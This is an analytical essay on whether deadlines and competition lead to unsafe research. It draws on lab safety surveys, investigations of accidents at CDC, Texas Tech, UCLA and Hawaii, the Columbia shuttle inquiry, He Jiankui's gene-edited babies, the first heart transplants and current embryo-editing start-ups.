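The largest body of evidence on safety comes from a 2012 international survey by the University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety, the software company BioRAFT and Nature Publishing Group. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news story from January 2013, gives the early results. Of roughly 2,400 scientists, 86 per cent thought their laboratories were safe, yet just under half had suffered an injury, such as an animal bite or chemical inhalation. Most injuries were minor, but 30 per cent of respondents had witnessed at least one that needed medical attention.

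About two-thirds of respondents said that people worked alone in their laboratory at least several times a week, with nobody there to help if an accident happened. Some 40 per cent of junior scientists said that people worked alone every day, compared with 26 per cent of senior scientists. Only 12 per cent of junior scientists said that safety took precedence over all other priorities in their laboratory, compared with 36 per cent of senior scientists. Senior scientists spend fewer hours at the bench and may not know what happens there.

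Respondents named "time and hassle" and "apathy" as the biggest obstacles to improving safety, closely followed by poor understanding of the requirements, a lack of leadership, and an emphasis on complying with rules instead of being safe. Nearly a fifth said that safety rules had reduced their laboratory's productivity. Lack of time was therefore a common complaint, but these answers don't show why researchers were short of time. They might have wanted to beat a rival, finish before a grant ended, or go home earlier.

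The organisers emailed the survey to scientists registered on *Nature*'s website and to research leaders, whom they asked to pass it on. The sample wasn't random, so the results can't show how common injuries are among scientists in general.

*Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015) reports a later analysis of the American responses by Imke Schroeder and colleagues. Among junior academic researchers whose supervisors didn't actively support safety, 72 per cent reported witnessing or experiencing at least three major injuries, compared with 36 per cent of those whose supervisors actively checked that work was safe. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that only 30 per cent of all respondents had witnessed a major injury, so the contrast between the groups is more informative than the percentages. Schroeder cautioned that the relationship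 was not necessarily causal.

The same analysis compared researchers in universities, government and industry. Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, give these figures for what researchers said they did:

| Precaution | Universities | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently wear a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wear eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |
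| Assess risks | 18% | 36% | 43% |

Companies also race to make discoveries, so competition alone probably doesn't explain why university researchers reported taking fewer precautions. The American workplace safety regulator's rules don't cover every university or everyone in a university laboratory, so differences in regulation may partly explain the gap. Industry researchers may also do different work, or be more reluctant to admit breaking their employer's rules.

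### How little is known about the causes

Ménard and Trant concluded that nobody had compiled comprehensive data on how often accidents or near misses happen in academic laboratories. The only study they found that properly tracked accidents across several institutions covered 574 accidents in Colorado between 1966 and 1984. Of these, 81 per cent happened in teaching laboratories, where students aren't racing to publish. They found no research on whether scientists' skills, experience or attitudes affect the chance of an accident.

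Ménard and Trant also found no research on whether attitudes to safety match behaviour. In a small Canadian study, 88 per cent of participants called safety a high priority in their laboratories, but only 40 per cent said they always wore protective equipment. That figure may be too high, since people know they ought to wear it. Ménard and Trant recommended watching researchers at work, which none of the studies they reviewed had done.

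In the University of Windsor's *Researchers shine light on lack of ‘safety culture’ in academic labs*, Trant said that safety is "mistakenly seen as a nuisance that gets in the way of research". The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014) had reached a similar view of academic chemistry after several serious accidents at American universities. Its expert committee wrote that some lab heads regard inspections and established safety procedures as a barrier to progress and an infringement of their academic freedom. Students and junior researchers depend on lab heads for money and training, so they may be afraid to raise concerns.

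The committee recommended that universities consider what academics do for safety when deciding on promotion, tenure and pay. This would give researchers a career reason to spend time on precautions. It also recommended that universities work out which kinds of research they can do safely with their resources. A laboratory with enough money for an experiment but not for the necessary training might then have to choose different work.

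The committee based its conclusions on conversations with researchers, visits to laboratories, studies of safety in other industries and its members' experience. It included senior chemists, young academics starting laboratories, and safety specialists, so it was well placed to describe the pressures of academic work. But without comprehensive accident records, it couldn't test whether laboratories under more pressure to produce had more accidents.

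The University of Maryland (2021) asked researchers whether they felt comfortable reporting safety problems "even if it costs money or delays research". This question comes closer to the conflict between speed and safety, but the survey didn't ask why a delay would matter. None of these surveys links competition for priority to unsafe practice. The surveys that asked about rivals measured secrecy, working time or the quality of research, and the safety surveys didn't ask whether a rival was working on the same problem.

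## What laboratory accident investigations say about time pressure

Accident investigators can ask what a particular researcher was doing before something went wrong, and why, which are questions the safety surveys left out. They interview witnesses and read laboratory notebooks, and in one case they checked when a scientist had used an electronic key card. Their reports are evidence about safety, although a mistake that causes an accident sometimes ruins the research too.

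### Fifty-one minutes at the CDC

In January 2014, an influenza laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received samples of two kinds of bird flu, H9N2 and H5N1. H9N2 usually causes only mild disease in poultry, but H5N1 is deadly to them, and the H5N1 strains in these samples were also highly virulent in people. On 17 January, a scientist added both viruses to cell cultures to grow more, and some H5N1 got into the H9N2.

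According to CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014), the scientist described working on H9N2 first, then decontaminating the safety cabinet, then working on H5N1. Each stage takes about 30 minutes, so the work needed at least 90 minutes. But the scientist last opened the virus freezer at 10:54 and signed out at 11:45, and those 51 minutes also had to include a shower and a change of clothes. The scientist admitted rushing to get to a noon laboratory meeting.

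The laboratories also had a larger deadline, a World Health Organization meeting on influenza vaccines in February. WHO holds these meetings twice a year, and CDC typically provides 50 to 75 per cent of the data. CDC's investigators found that its influenza laboratories were under substantial pressure to produce these data, and everyone they interviewed from the influenza division described juggling many competing tasks. This pressure came from schedules rather than competition, since nobody was trying to beat CDC to a result and the scientist stood to gain no credit by finishing before noon.

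In March, CDC unknowingly sent the contaminated virus to a Department of Agriculture laboratory that wanted a mild strain for a poultry vaccine study. After chickens died unexpectedly, the laboratory identified the H5N1 and told CDC on 23 May, but CDC's leaders didn't learn of it until 9 July. As far as CDC knows, nobody was exposed. American laboratories must handle all foreign bird flu under strict containment, so the precautions were adequate for H5N1 even though nobody knew it was there.

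Skipping those steps lowered the quality of the research as well as its safety. The mistake wasted the poultry researchers' time, and a second CDC team got odd results from the contaminated virus while testing antiviral drugs.

CDC concluded that the most likely causes of the contamination were the scientist's failure to follow best practice and the lack of an approved written procedure for the team's work. It listed the heavy workload seventh among ten findings and recommended cutting lower-priority work. A written procedure alone might not have prevented the contamination, because the scientist could already describe the right steps but had not left enough time for them.

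Even in this case, the evidence that haste caused the accident is incomplete. The scientist had kept no notes of the procedure and, nearly six months later, couldn't remember the details. CDC could show that the scientist had worked too quickly, but not which step went wrong. The scientist may have had both viruses in the cabinet at once, or may have worked with the H5N1 first and cleaned up badly afterwards.

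Summaries of the case could also leave out haste. A press statement from CDC (2014) gave the two likely causes but not the noon meeting or the workload. Reuters' *Sloppy science blamed for U.S. bird flu scare* (2014) opened with the rush to the meeting, and CIDRAP's *CDC probe of H5N1 cross-contamination reveals protocol lapses, reporting delays* mentioned both the meeting and the workload. Anyone who counted the causes of accidents from official summaries would have missed time pressure in this case, even though it is the best-documented example.

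### A larger batch at Texas Tech

On 7 January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers in an explosion that also burned his hands and face and injured one of his eyes. He was making and testing new explosives for a project to help the US government detect them. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot punish anyone, described the case in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*.

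The student and a newer colleague had been making between 50 and 300 milligrams of the explosive at a time. They needed several batches for their tests and worried that the batches would differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once. The professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but they had told only some students and relied on them to tell the others. None of the students the CSB interviewed knew of a strict limit.

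The product came out in clumps, and the student wanted evenly sized particles, so he ground about half of it with a mortar and pestle. He took off his goggles when he finished, then went back to stir the powder once more, and it exploded.

Making a single batch saved work, but the students took the greater physical risk partly to get better data, since every test would use the same material. Saving work also does not explain why the batch was so large. The test that needed the most material involved dropping a hammer on samples of up to 20 milligrams. Even 30 drops, together with the two heat tests that the CSB describes, would have used less than a gram.

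The CSB blamed the lack of a proper hazard evaluation and weak oversight at every level of the university. Safety inspectors often found violations in the chemistry laboratories but had no power to close the laboratories, and often nobody fixed the problems. Some professors felt that inspections interfered with their research. The research groups met every week but mainly discussed results rather than methods or safety.

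About three years earlier, another student in the same groups had mixed up units and made 30 grams of an explosive. A professor heard about this at a group meeting and immediately divided the explosive into smaller, safer amounts. The student who was later injured saw this happen, but the groups didn't turn the lesson into a written rule.

The CSB never mentions pressure to publish, a deadline or a rival team. It notes that the Department of Homeland Security, which funded the project, reviewed the project's accomplishments and goals each year. But it considered only whether the department had attached safety conditions to the money, not whether the yearly review had made anyone hurry. The omission therefore doesn't rule out that the students felt pressure.

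Any time they saved was small compared with the time the project lost. Work with explosives stopped for about four months at Texas Tech and for up to ten months at its partner universities.

### The UCLA fire

Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate, had worked in a chemistry laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for less than three months when she was burned on 29 December 2008. She was using a syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire on contact with air, when the plunger came out. She was wearing a synthetic sweatshirt and no lab coat. She died of her burns 18 days later.

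Baudendistel investigated the accident for California's workplace safety agency (*University of California Los Angeles, Investigation Report*, 2009). Sangji had carried out the reaction in October and was repeating it at three times the scale. She was trying to draw about 53 millilitres at a time into a 60-millilitre syringe, although published advice was to use a syringe with at least twice the volume being transferred. Her needle was also much shorter than the manufacturer recommended, so she had to tilt the bottle or lay it on its side.

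Many of these practices were normal in her laboratory, so they may not mean that she was in a hurry. The senior colleague who was supposed to have trained Sangji used many of the same improper techniques and didn't think he had ever read the manufacturer's instructions. Two months before the fire, an inspector found people in the laboratory working without lab coats. The university's safety office knew this was common across the campus and regarded it as part of the culture.

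Baudendistel blamed the fire on poor training, a lack of proper procedures and a failure to make sure that staff wore protective clothing. He did not list pressure to publish as a cause. His report describes a new laboratory whose professor had arrived in July with $3.2 million in start-up funds, was using temporary rooms, and expected his research staff to grow from about seven people to more than 20. A new laboratory may well be in a hurry for results, but Baudendistel gave these details as background, not as an explanation for the fire.

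He was investigating whether anyone had broken the law. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Tragic lab accident kills young worker* (2012), his bureau recommended charging the university and the professor with involuntary manslaughter. The university and the professor called the fire a tragic accident and said that Sangji had used appropriate methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA lab fire probe criticized*. Prosecutors charged both with breaking workplace safety law but later reached agreements with them, and neither was convicted. In a case like this, a missing training record can help to prove an offence, but a laboratory's wish to publish quickly neither proves nor excuses one.

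### The Hawaii explosion

On 16 March 2016, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Hawaii at Manoa lost an arm when a tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded. She was feeding the gases to bacteria that make a raw material for plastics. In *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion*, Merlic, Ngai and colleagues (2016) concluded that static electricity had probably ignited the mixture when she touched the tank's pressure gauge. The tank was an inexpensive model made for compressed air, and its instructions warned against using it for flammable gases.

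The researcher was cautious at first. In notes for a meeting with her supervisor the previous October, she asked whether they needed to keep oxygen below the level at which the mixture could explode, and whether she should write a risk assessment. The investigators found no answers to these questions, and she didn't raise such concerns in her later notes.

She and her supervisor later decided to mix the gases in advance in a 13-gallon tank, large enough to supply an experiment for three days. This was simpler and cheaper than supplying the gases separately, and it gave the bacteria a uniform mixture. She also used a smaller vessel, which the laboratory had recently fitted with a more accurate digital gauge to track how much gas the bacteria consumed. As at Texas Tech, some of the changes that made the work more dangerous were also meant to improve the experiment.

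The day before the accident, she heard a crack inside the smaller vessel when she pressed the button on its gauge. She opened it and found the culture dishes burned and cracked. Her supervisor advised her not to use that vessel again, but she kept using the large tank, which held the same kind of mixture and had the same model of gauge. It exploded the next day, after she filled it for the eleventh time. She had also reported electric shocks from both containers.

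In their second report, on the university's safety programme, Merlic and colleagues suggested that the laboratory's members missed these warnings because they had become used to the danger. People tend to underestimate a hazard they have chosen to work with and feel able to control. This complacency can develop without any deadline or rival, and each filling that ended safely would have reinforced it.

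Of the investigators in these cases, only Merlic and colleagues named pressure to publish as a problem. They described "a drive inspired by real and perceived pressures to produce results" for papers and funding, and said it can lead researchers to value results above safety. But they were describing academic laboratories in general, and didn't connect the remark to any paper, grant or competitor in the laboratory they investigated. They also couldn't ask the injured researcher whether she had felt hurried, because she wasn't available for an interview when they visited.

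The investigators' recommendations covered training, inspections, written procedures and expert review of dangerous experiments. They believed the accident would probably not have happened if colleagues at the institute had reviewed the plan. None of the recommendations would reduce the pressure to publish or win grants, although the investigators acknowledged that new faculty find a demanding safety programme daunting while trying to establish their careers.

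### How the Columbia inquiry documented a deadline

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) investigated schedule pressure much more thoroughly. It examined the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Board studied more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews.

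The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA was determined to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 by 19 February 2004. Managers received a computer screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the Board that there was no undue pressure to meet it, but staff in the shuttle and station programmes said that there was, and some had begun to worry about safety. The Board decided that the evidence supported the staff's account.

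The Board also examined how managers had responded to an earlier strike, in October 2002, when foam from the same part of the tank hit one of another shuttle's boosters. Managers didn't classify this as a problem to resolve before the next flight, and the deadline for studying it slipped until after *Columbia*'s mission. While *Columbia* was in orbit, the chair of its mission management team wrote in an email that the rationale for flying after the October strike had been "lousy". The Board concluded that managers were concerned about the new strike mostly because it might delay later flights, not because it might endanger the crew.

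Much of this evidence was written before the accident, so hindsight could not have influenced it. The Board also questioned both the managers who set the schedule and the people who had to meet it, and their answers differed. A laboratory inquiry could do the same by collecting grant deadlines, drafts of papers and emails about competitors, and interviewing students separately from their supervisors. Similar records could show whether a launch date cut short an AI model's safety testing.

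But the Board could not prove that the deadline had caused the disaster. Shuttles had been losing foam long before NASA set the Node 2 date, and managers had come to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. They might have dismissed the October strike even with a relaxed schedule. NASA, like CDC, was also trying to meet a date rather than beat a competitor.

### What investigators can and cannot see

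The laboratory investigators had very different records to work with.

| Accident | Main records of the work | Account from the person doing it | Pressure that investigators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, 2014 | Key-card times, but no notes of the procedure | Interviewed almost six months later | Noon meeting, workload and February deadline |
| Texas Tech, 2010 | Undated notebooks | Interviewed | None |
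| UCLA, 2008 | Photographs of the scene and an earlier safety inspection | Spoke to fire investigators in hospital | None among the main causes |
| Hawaii, 2016 | Notebook entries on 11 tank fillings | Not available for interview | Pressure to publish and win funding, in academic laboratories generally |

The clearest evidence of haste comes from the one case with a precise record of how long the work took. Without the key card record, CDC would have had only the scientist's claim to have followed the procedure properly. Researchers elsewhere may also have hurried, but investigators could hardly have established this from undated notebooks.

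Investigators' methods also affect what they find. The CSB used the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which treats an organization's safety measures as slices of cheese whose holes are weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The model is good for finding missing training or weak inspections. Pressure to publish might lead people to neglect several safety measures at once, but it is not one itself, so an investigator who examines the measures one at a time may not notice it.

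A missing procedure is also easier to prove and fix than pressure from a rival. An investigator can ask for the document, find that it doesn't exist and recommend that someone write it. To show that a student skipped a precaution because of a rival, the investigator would have to learn what the student believed about the rival and what the student would have done without one. The student's supervisor might have good reason not to discuss the rivalry.

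Other biases could make pressure look more important than it was. Once people know an accident has happened, an ordinary rush to a meeting looks like an obvious cause. Someone under investigation may also find it easier to admit to being rushed than to being careless or not knowing the rules.

Even a perfect set of accident reports would not show whether rushing raises the risk of an accident, because it would leave out the rushed work that ended safely. Suppose a laboratory carries out 10,000 procedures and has ten accidents, four of them during rushed work. The reports would be the same whether staff rushed 4,000 of the procedures or only 1,000. In the first case, the accident rate would be the same for rushed and unrushed work, but in the second it would be six times as high for rushed work.

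The sample of investigated accidents is also small and far from random. By the time of its Texas Tech study, the CSB had gathered preliminary information on 120 accidents in university laboratories since 2001. Its *Laboratory Safety* page lists only one full investigation of a research laboratory accident, the Texas Tech explosion. Accidents that kill or maim someone are the most likely to be investigated in detail, and they may have different causes from minor accidents, which are more common.

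CDC may have been able to make a fairer comparison. It recommended testing all the cultures the scientist had prepared since the contamination and in the year before it, to look for other mix-ups. If the key-card records also covered the sessions for those cultures, CDC could have checked whether shorter sessions produced more contaminated cultures.

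## He Jiankui's gene-edited babies and earlier medical races

In January 2019, Chinese investigators reported on the birth of the first gene-edited children and concluded that the scientist responsible, He Jiankui, had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain". Accident investigators seldom name a motive for haste. Unlike the laboratory accidents, this was a risk he planned for more than a year. Most of the risk fell on the children, who could not consent to it.

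### From the plan to the prison sentence

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, wanted to make children resistant to HIV. He planned to use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable the CCR5 gene in embryos. The gene codes for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. Changes to an embryo's DNA can pass to later generations, and many scientists thought nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

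*The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) traces how He Jiankui's trial began. In January 2017, He told a small meeting in California that it would be "extremely irresponsible" to create gene-edited people before solving CRISPR's safety problems, such as cuts in the wrong place. Five weeks later, he asked a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee for permission to create them. A Beijing AIDS advocacy group helped him find couples with fertility problems in which the husband had HIV. The first two couples came to the university on 10 June and agreed to take part, and six more joined later. In July, he urged a CRISPR conference to go slowly with embryo editing because one failure might kill the field, but he did not mention the trial he had already begun.

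A woman in the trial was pregnant by April 2018 and gave birth to twin girls that October. He Jiankui and his publicist, Ryan Ferrell, planned to reveal the births in a scientific paper and an exclusive Associated Press story, published together a month or two after an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. But He Jiankui described the trial in a public Chinese registry without telling Ferrell. He did this on 8 November, long after the work had begun, according to Discover's *Chinese Scientist Claims He's Created World’s First Gene-Edited Babies*. A reporter for MIT Technology Review found the entry and broke the story on 26 November, the day before the summit. The Associated Press then reported the births, and He Jiankui posted unfinished videos defending the experiment. On 28 November, he told the summit that a second woman was pregnant.

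He Jiankui's university said it had known nothing about the project. Investigators reported through Xinhua, the state news agency, that he had forged documents, evaded supervision and misrepresented blood tests. In December 2019, a court convicted him and two collaborators of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. Lei and Qiu (2020), in *Chinese Bioethicists*, complained that the court itself had explained nothing and that Xinhua's summary was ambiguous.

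### The risks to the children

The couples didn't need gene editing to have children without HIV, because washing the husband's sperm could remove the virus, and the trial included this step. He Jiankui meant the edit to protect the children from catching HIV later in life, which people can avoid in other ways. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who advised one of He's companies, thought the experiment met no real medical need and told him he was risking the child's health.

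The editing also fell short of its aim. Everyone inherits two copies of the CCR5 gene, and He Jiankui told the summit that one of the girls did not have the edit in both. She was therefore exposed to the risks of editing without getting the promised protection.

Another danger was mosaicism, in which cells in the same embryo have different DNA, for example because CRISPR keeps cutting after the first cell has divided. Testing a few cells can't show what the rest contain. Cuts may also go unrepaired. *Designing babies* (2025) reports that two Oxford scientists, Wells and Kubikova, used CRISPR to make 53 cuts in the DNA of donated embryos, and 21 remained unrepaired. An embryo struggles to repair its DNA in its first two or three days, when it relies mostly on molecules from the egg.

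The consent forms offered the couples the prospect of a baby "naturally immunized against AIDS". *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* criticizes the team for not explaining other ways to prevent infection. It adds that treatment and allowances worth $40,000 could have clouded the parents' judgment.

The ethics application carried seven signatures. The committee's chair had once been a director of Direct Genomics, He Jiankui's DNA-sequencing company. The hospital later said that it suspected forgery and that the committee had never met about the project. Depending on whether the signatures were genuine, the project had either approval from a committee whose chair had a conflict of interest or no ethics review at all.

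### Was he trying to be first?

The most useful evidence is He Jiankui's application to the ethics committee, which he wrote before anyone had accused him of anything. The bioethicist Jing-Bao Nie translates part of it in *He Jiankui's Genetic Misadventure* (2018). In the application, He predicted that the project would "stand out in the increasingly intense international competition of gene editing technologies". He also called the work more significant than IVF, which had won a Nobel Prize in 2010.

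He Jiankui's plans for publicity also suggest that he wanted to be first. He hired Ferrell full time once the woman was pregnant, and he emailed Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of CRISPR, to announce the birth and send her a manuscript about the experiment. He told the Associated Press that he felt a responsibility "not just to make a first, but also make it an example" (Medical Xpress, 2018). In early 2019, he admitted in an email that he had "pushed too quickly" into a first-of-its-kind study without talking openly to regulators, scientists and the public.

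The investigators' finding that He Jiankui acted for fame and gain adds little to this. They published no evidence for it, and no outsiders took part in the inquiry. The government of Guangdong province, where the inquiry took place, had funded some of his research, so officials there had reason to blame his personal ambition.

But He Jiankui could have wanted to be first without being in a priority race, and Cohen names no other team that was preparing a pregnancy. He may have feared a rival who didn't exist, as structural biologists often seem to, but he didn't behave like someone afraid of getting scooped. Ferrell counted five dozen people outside the project who knew or suspected what was happening, including leading geneticists, and the publicity plan meant waiting at least two months after the birth to claim credit. The secrecy makes more sense as a way to avoid people who could have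 stopped him.

He Jiankui wrote in a text message that he had decided to announce the birth around 20 November, before the summit. His alarmed staff asked Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, to persuade him to wait for the paper.

### Money, country and conviction

He Jiankui could also have expected to make money. Nie reports that he owned or held large stakes in at least seven gene companies. A paper on the ethics of embryo editing that his team published that November nevertheless declared no competing financial interests. In August 2017, he asked a consultant to find investors for a company in "genetic medical tourism". He backed out of a meeting with investors in January 2018, and the consultant guessed that he wanted to make a splash first. A year after making that request, he was discussing a clinic in China with a New York fertility doctor. Being first would have brought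 him both fame and customers, so it is unclear from his conduct which he wanted more.

Nie puts more weight on China's drive to become a scientific superpower. Shenzhen had recruited He Jiankui with a reported $6 million in start-up funds, and the central government had chosen him for its most prestigious talent programme. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article hailing the births as a milestone for China, then removed it. This explanation is compatible with his wish to be first, because national ambition may be why being first was worth so much to him.

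He also seems to have believed that he was doing good. He told the couples he wanted to spare their children the stigma of HIV, and he assured the summit's organizers that he had met all the criteria in the published guidelines. Cohen (2018), in *After last week’s shock, scientists scramble to prevent more gene-edited babies*, describes him as surprised by the outrage. His planned publicity campaign also makes it unlikely that he expected disgrace. But a scientist can sincerely believe in the benefits of a discovery and also want to be the first to make it.

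Weak oversight and silent colleagues help explain why nobody stopped He Jiankui. In 2017, a committee of the US National Academies reported that trials of embryo editing might be permissible under strict conditions. Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?*, note that He Jiankui cited the report in support of his experiment. Several committee members answered that he had ignored their conditions.

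Some of the scientists He Jiankui confided in tried to dissuade him, but they didn't raise the alarm in public. Quake discouraged the experiment, but replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" when told of the pregnancy. Mello asked not to be kept informed. Those who have spoken about their silence defend it partly by saying they were unsure what he intended (Kofler, 2019, *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*). Their silence made it easier for him to proceed, but it doesn't explain why he wanted to.

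### What one case can prove

If the tenth gene-edited birth would have brought as much credit as the first, He Jiankui would have lost less by waiting for better animal studies or consulting regulators, and he might have started with a disease that couples could not otherwise avoid passing on. He had told the consultant that he would show that editing worked on CCR5 and then move on to genes linked to heart disease, so the first children were partly a demonstration. Even with equal credit for later births, he would still have had commercial reasons to demonstrate the method early, and oversight would have been just as weak. Giving runners-up more credit slows teams down in the models of scientific races, but it might have done little here because there was no known runner-up.

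He Jiankui's case shows that scientists' disapproval and voluntary guidelines are not always enough to stop a determined researcher. He wrote about standing out from international competitors before he recruited anyone. But a single case can't show how often ambition leads to such risks, or that he would have held back without it.

Looking only at famous cases, like looking only at accident reports, also leaves out the people who stopped before anyone was at risk. MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018) describes Junjiu Huang, a scientist in Guangzhou who in 2015 became the first to report using CRISPR on human embryos. His experiment did not produce a child. Leading Western journals rejected his paper, partly on ethical grounds.

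### The race to transplant a heart

The first heart transplant was closer to a true priority race, because several surgeons were openly preparing for the same operation. Norman Shumway and Richard Lower had transplanted a heart from one dog to another in 1959 and spent years refining the technique. *Christiaan Neethling Barnard* (Stolf, 2026) reports that by late 1967 Shumway in California, Lower in Virginia and Adrian Kantrowitz in New York had all announced that they were ready to operate on a person or had nearly done so. Stanford Medicine's *Magical moment* dates Shumway's announcement to 20 November. On 3 December, Christiaan Barnard operated in Cape Town, using Shumway's technique. Barnard's patient, Louis Washkansky, lived for 18 days.

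Barnard had done less groundwork than the Americans. The New Atlantis (2007) reports that Shumway and Lower had operated on hundreds of dogs, with an excellent survival rate, while Barnard had operated on a few dozen, none of which lived more than ten days. Cooper (2018), in *Christiaan Barnard*, explains that Barnard was practising the surgery and made little attempt to keep the dogs alive. Barnard had also spent three months in Virginia learning how to treat rejection, the immune system's attack on a transplanted organ, but his two main assistants had never seen a heart transplant, even in a dog.

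The rules on donors helped decide who won. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *50 Years of Heart Transplants* says that the American surgeons had to wait until a donor's heart had stopped, which usually made the heart unsuitable. South African law let a doctor decide when a patient was dead. Barnard still waited about six minutes for the donor's heart to stop, to avoid legal trouble, and then struggled to get it to beat strongly in Washkansky's chest. So he took a risk that had deterred his rivals, even though the law might have let him avoid it.

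It is less clear that Barnard took this risk to win. He didn't tell the hospital's superintendent or the head of surgery beforehand, or arrange for photographs. He later told Cooper that the team "honestly didn't think it was a big deal". This was a recollection, and Barnard did telephone a well-placed politician soon after the operation, but he prepared far less for publicity than He Jiankui did.

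### The rush after the race was over

Most of the failed heart transplants came after Barnard had won the race. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center, surgeons performed 104 heart transplants in 1968, and only 10 of the patients survived. In 1971, *Life* magazine counted 166 transplants to date, with 23 recipients still alive.

None of these later surgeons could be first in the world, so that prize can't explain the rush. They could still be first in a country or a city, or first by a narrower definition, such as the first to succeed. Kantrowitz operated on a baby three days after Barnard's transplant, and the baby lived for only a few hours. Decades later, in *Transplant innovation and ethical challenges* (Cooley, Fung and colleagues), Denton Cooley wrote that his Houston team had performed the first "successful" transplant in the United States in April 1968, after attempts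 by Shumway and Kantrowitz.

Unlike He Jiankui's case, that of the Brazilian surgeon Euryclides de Jesus Zerbini allows a comparison of his judgment before and after someone else went first. Stolf reports that colleagues had twice suggested a heart transplant to Zerbini, who thought it premature. The day after Barnard's operation, Zerbini began preparing a team, and he operated in May 1968. One patient's survival for a day was some evidence that the surgery could work, but showed almost nothing about rejection, the main unsolved problem. Barnard's example seems to have influenced Zerbini more than the medical evidence justified, although Zerbini may also have wanted to offer dying patients a chance that others now had.

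The death toll overstates the harm, because most recipients were already close to death. Shumway's first patient, Mike Kasperak, had a failing heart and died 15 days after the transplant. His widow said he had gained 15 days and that she had no regrets. The parents in He Jiankui's trial, by contrast, could have had children free of HIV without gene editing.

Barnard, who won the race to perform the first human heart transplant, did not have the worst results. His first four patients lived for more than 200 days on average, while many patients elsewhere died within days or weeks. Four patients are too few to show that he was more skilled, but the surgeons who hurried to follow him evidently did no better, even though they could no longer be first.

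The rush was also a poor way to learn. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that 50 teams performed 150 transplants in 1968 and 1969, an average of three each. A team could learn little from three patients about selecting recipients or treating rejection. John Fung, a liver transplant surgeon, argues in Cooley and colleagues, however, that if surgeons had gone step by step, the field of transplantation might not be "a tenth as far along". Bold early operations may well have been necessary, but that doesn't mean 50 teams had to attempt them at once.

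Many surgeons soon stopped performing heart transplants. *Heart Transplant Moratorium*, by Fox and Swazey, reports that the Montreal Heart Institute suspended its programme in January 1969. Cooley's team also stopped after its patients kept dying. In 1970, surgeons performed only 18 transplants worldwide, and the American Heart Association called for a voluntary moratorium. Shumway's team ignored it and kept working on patient selection and rejection. Other hospitals returned in large numbers only in the 1980s, when cyclosporine, a better anti-rejection drug, became available.

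Heart surgeons could see their failures within weeks, which helped to end the rush. Harm from embryo editing might not appear for decades, or until the next generation, so a similar rush could go much further before anyone had reason to stop.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

He Jiankui returned to research after prison and promoted a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. The organizers of an academic meeting about his plans found little substance in them and worried that he might endanger another vulnerable group, according to University of Kent's *Looking Back into the Future* (2023). By 2025 he was working on embryos again, this time on a rare gene variant that protects against Alzheimer's disease, and had promised not to create any more pregnancies. He told NPR that the twins were healthy but declined to answer more detailed questions, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene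 editing embryos* (2025).

Several companies now hope to sell embryo editing. 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, describes their prospects:

| Company | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Preventive | Raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| Manhattan Genomics | Dissolved after its founders disagreed over where to operate |
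| Bootstrap Bio | Closed in late 2025 because it couldn't raise more money |
| Origin Genomics | Founded in March 2026 by Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics |
| Nucleus Genomics | Sells embryo screening for $9,999, funds editing research at Columbia University and hopes to offer editing later |

Neither company that closed had announced a scientific breakthrough. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin says it wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Some supporters of the technology also want to use it to raise intelligence. Robin Lovell-Badge, the biologist who chaired He Jiankui's session in Hong Kong, calls such plans very unreliable and says most of the start-ups lack scientific credibility.

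The technique has improved. On 1 June 2026, a group led by Dieter Egli at Columbia reported correcting disease-related variants in embryos with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. But Scientific American reported that most of the edited embryos were mosaic. The group released its results before peer review, and The Hastings Center's *Off Target* objected that the wide press coverage made the technology look safer and more inevitable than the evidence supports. Publicizing results early is much less risky than starting a pregnancy, and outside experts could examine the data before anyone used the method in a clinic.

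The competition is now at least partly commercial, but the companies compete for investors more than for customers. Many countries forbid using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and in 2025 three gene and cell therapy organizations proposed a ten-year moratorium. Bootstrap's founder, Chase Denecke, expected the first customers to be couples who travelled to countries with looser rules, much as He Jiankui had planned to offer medical tourism. Preventive says it won't sacrifice safety standards to move faster, which is easy to promise while it has no product to sell. Still, there is no sign so far that any of these companies has cut short a safety test to beat another.

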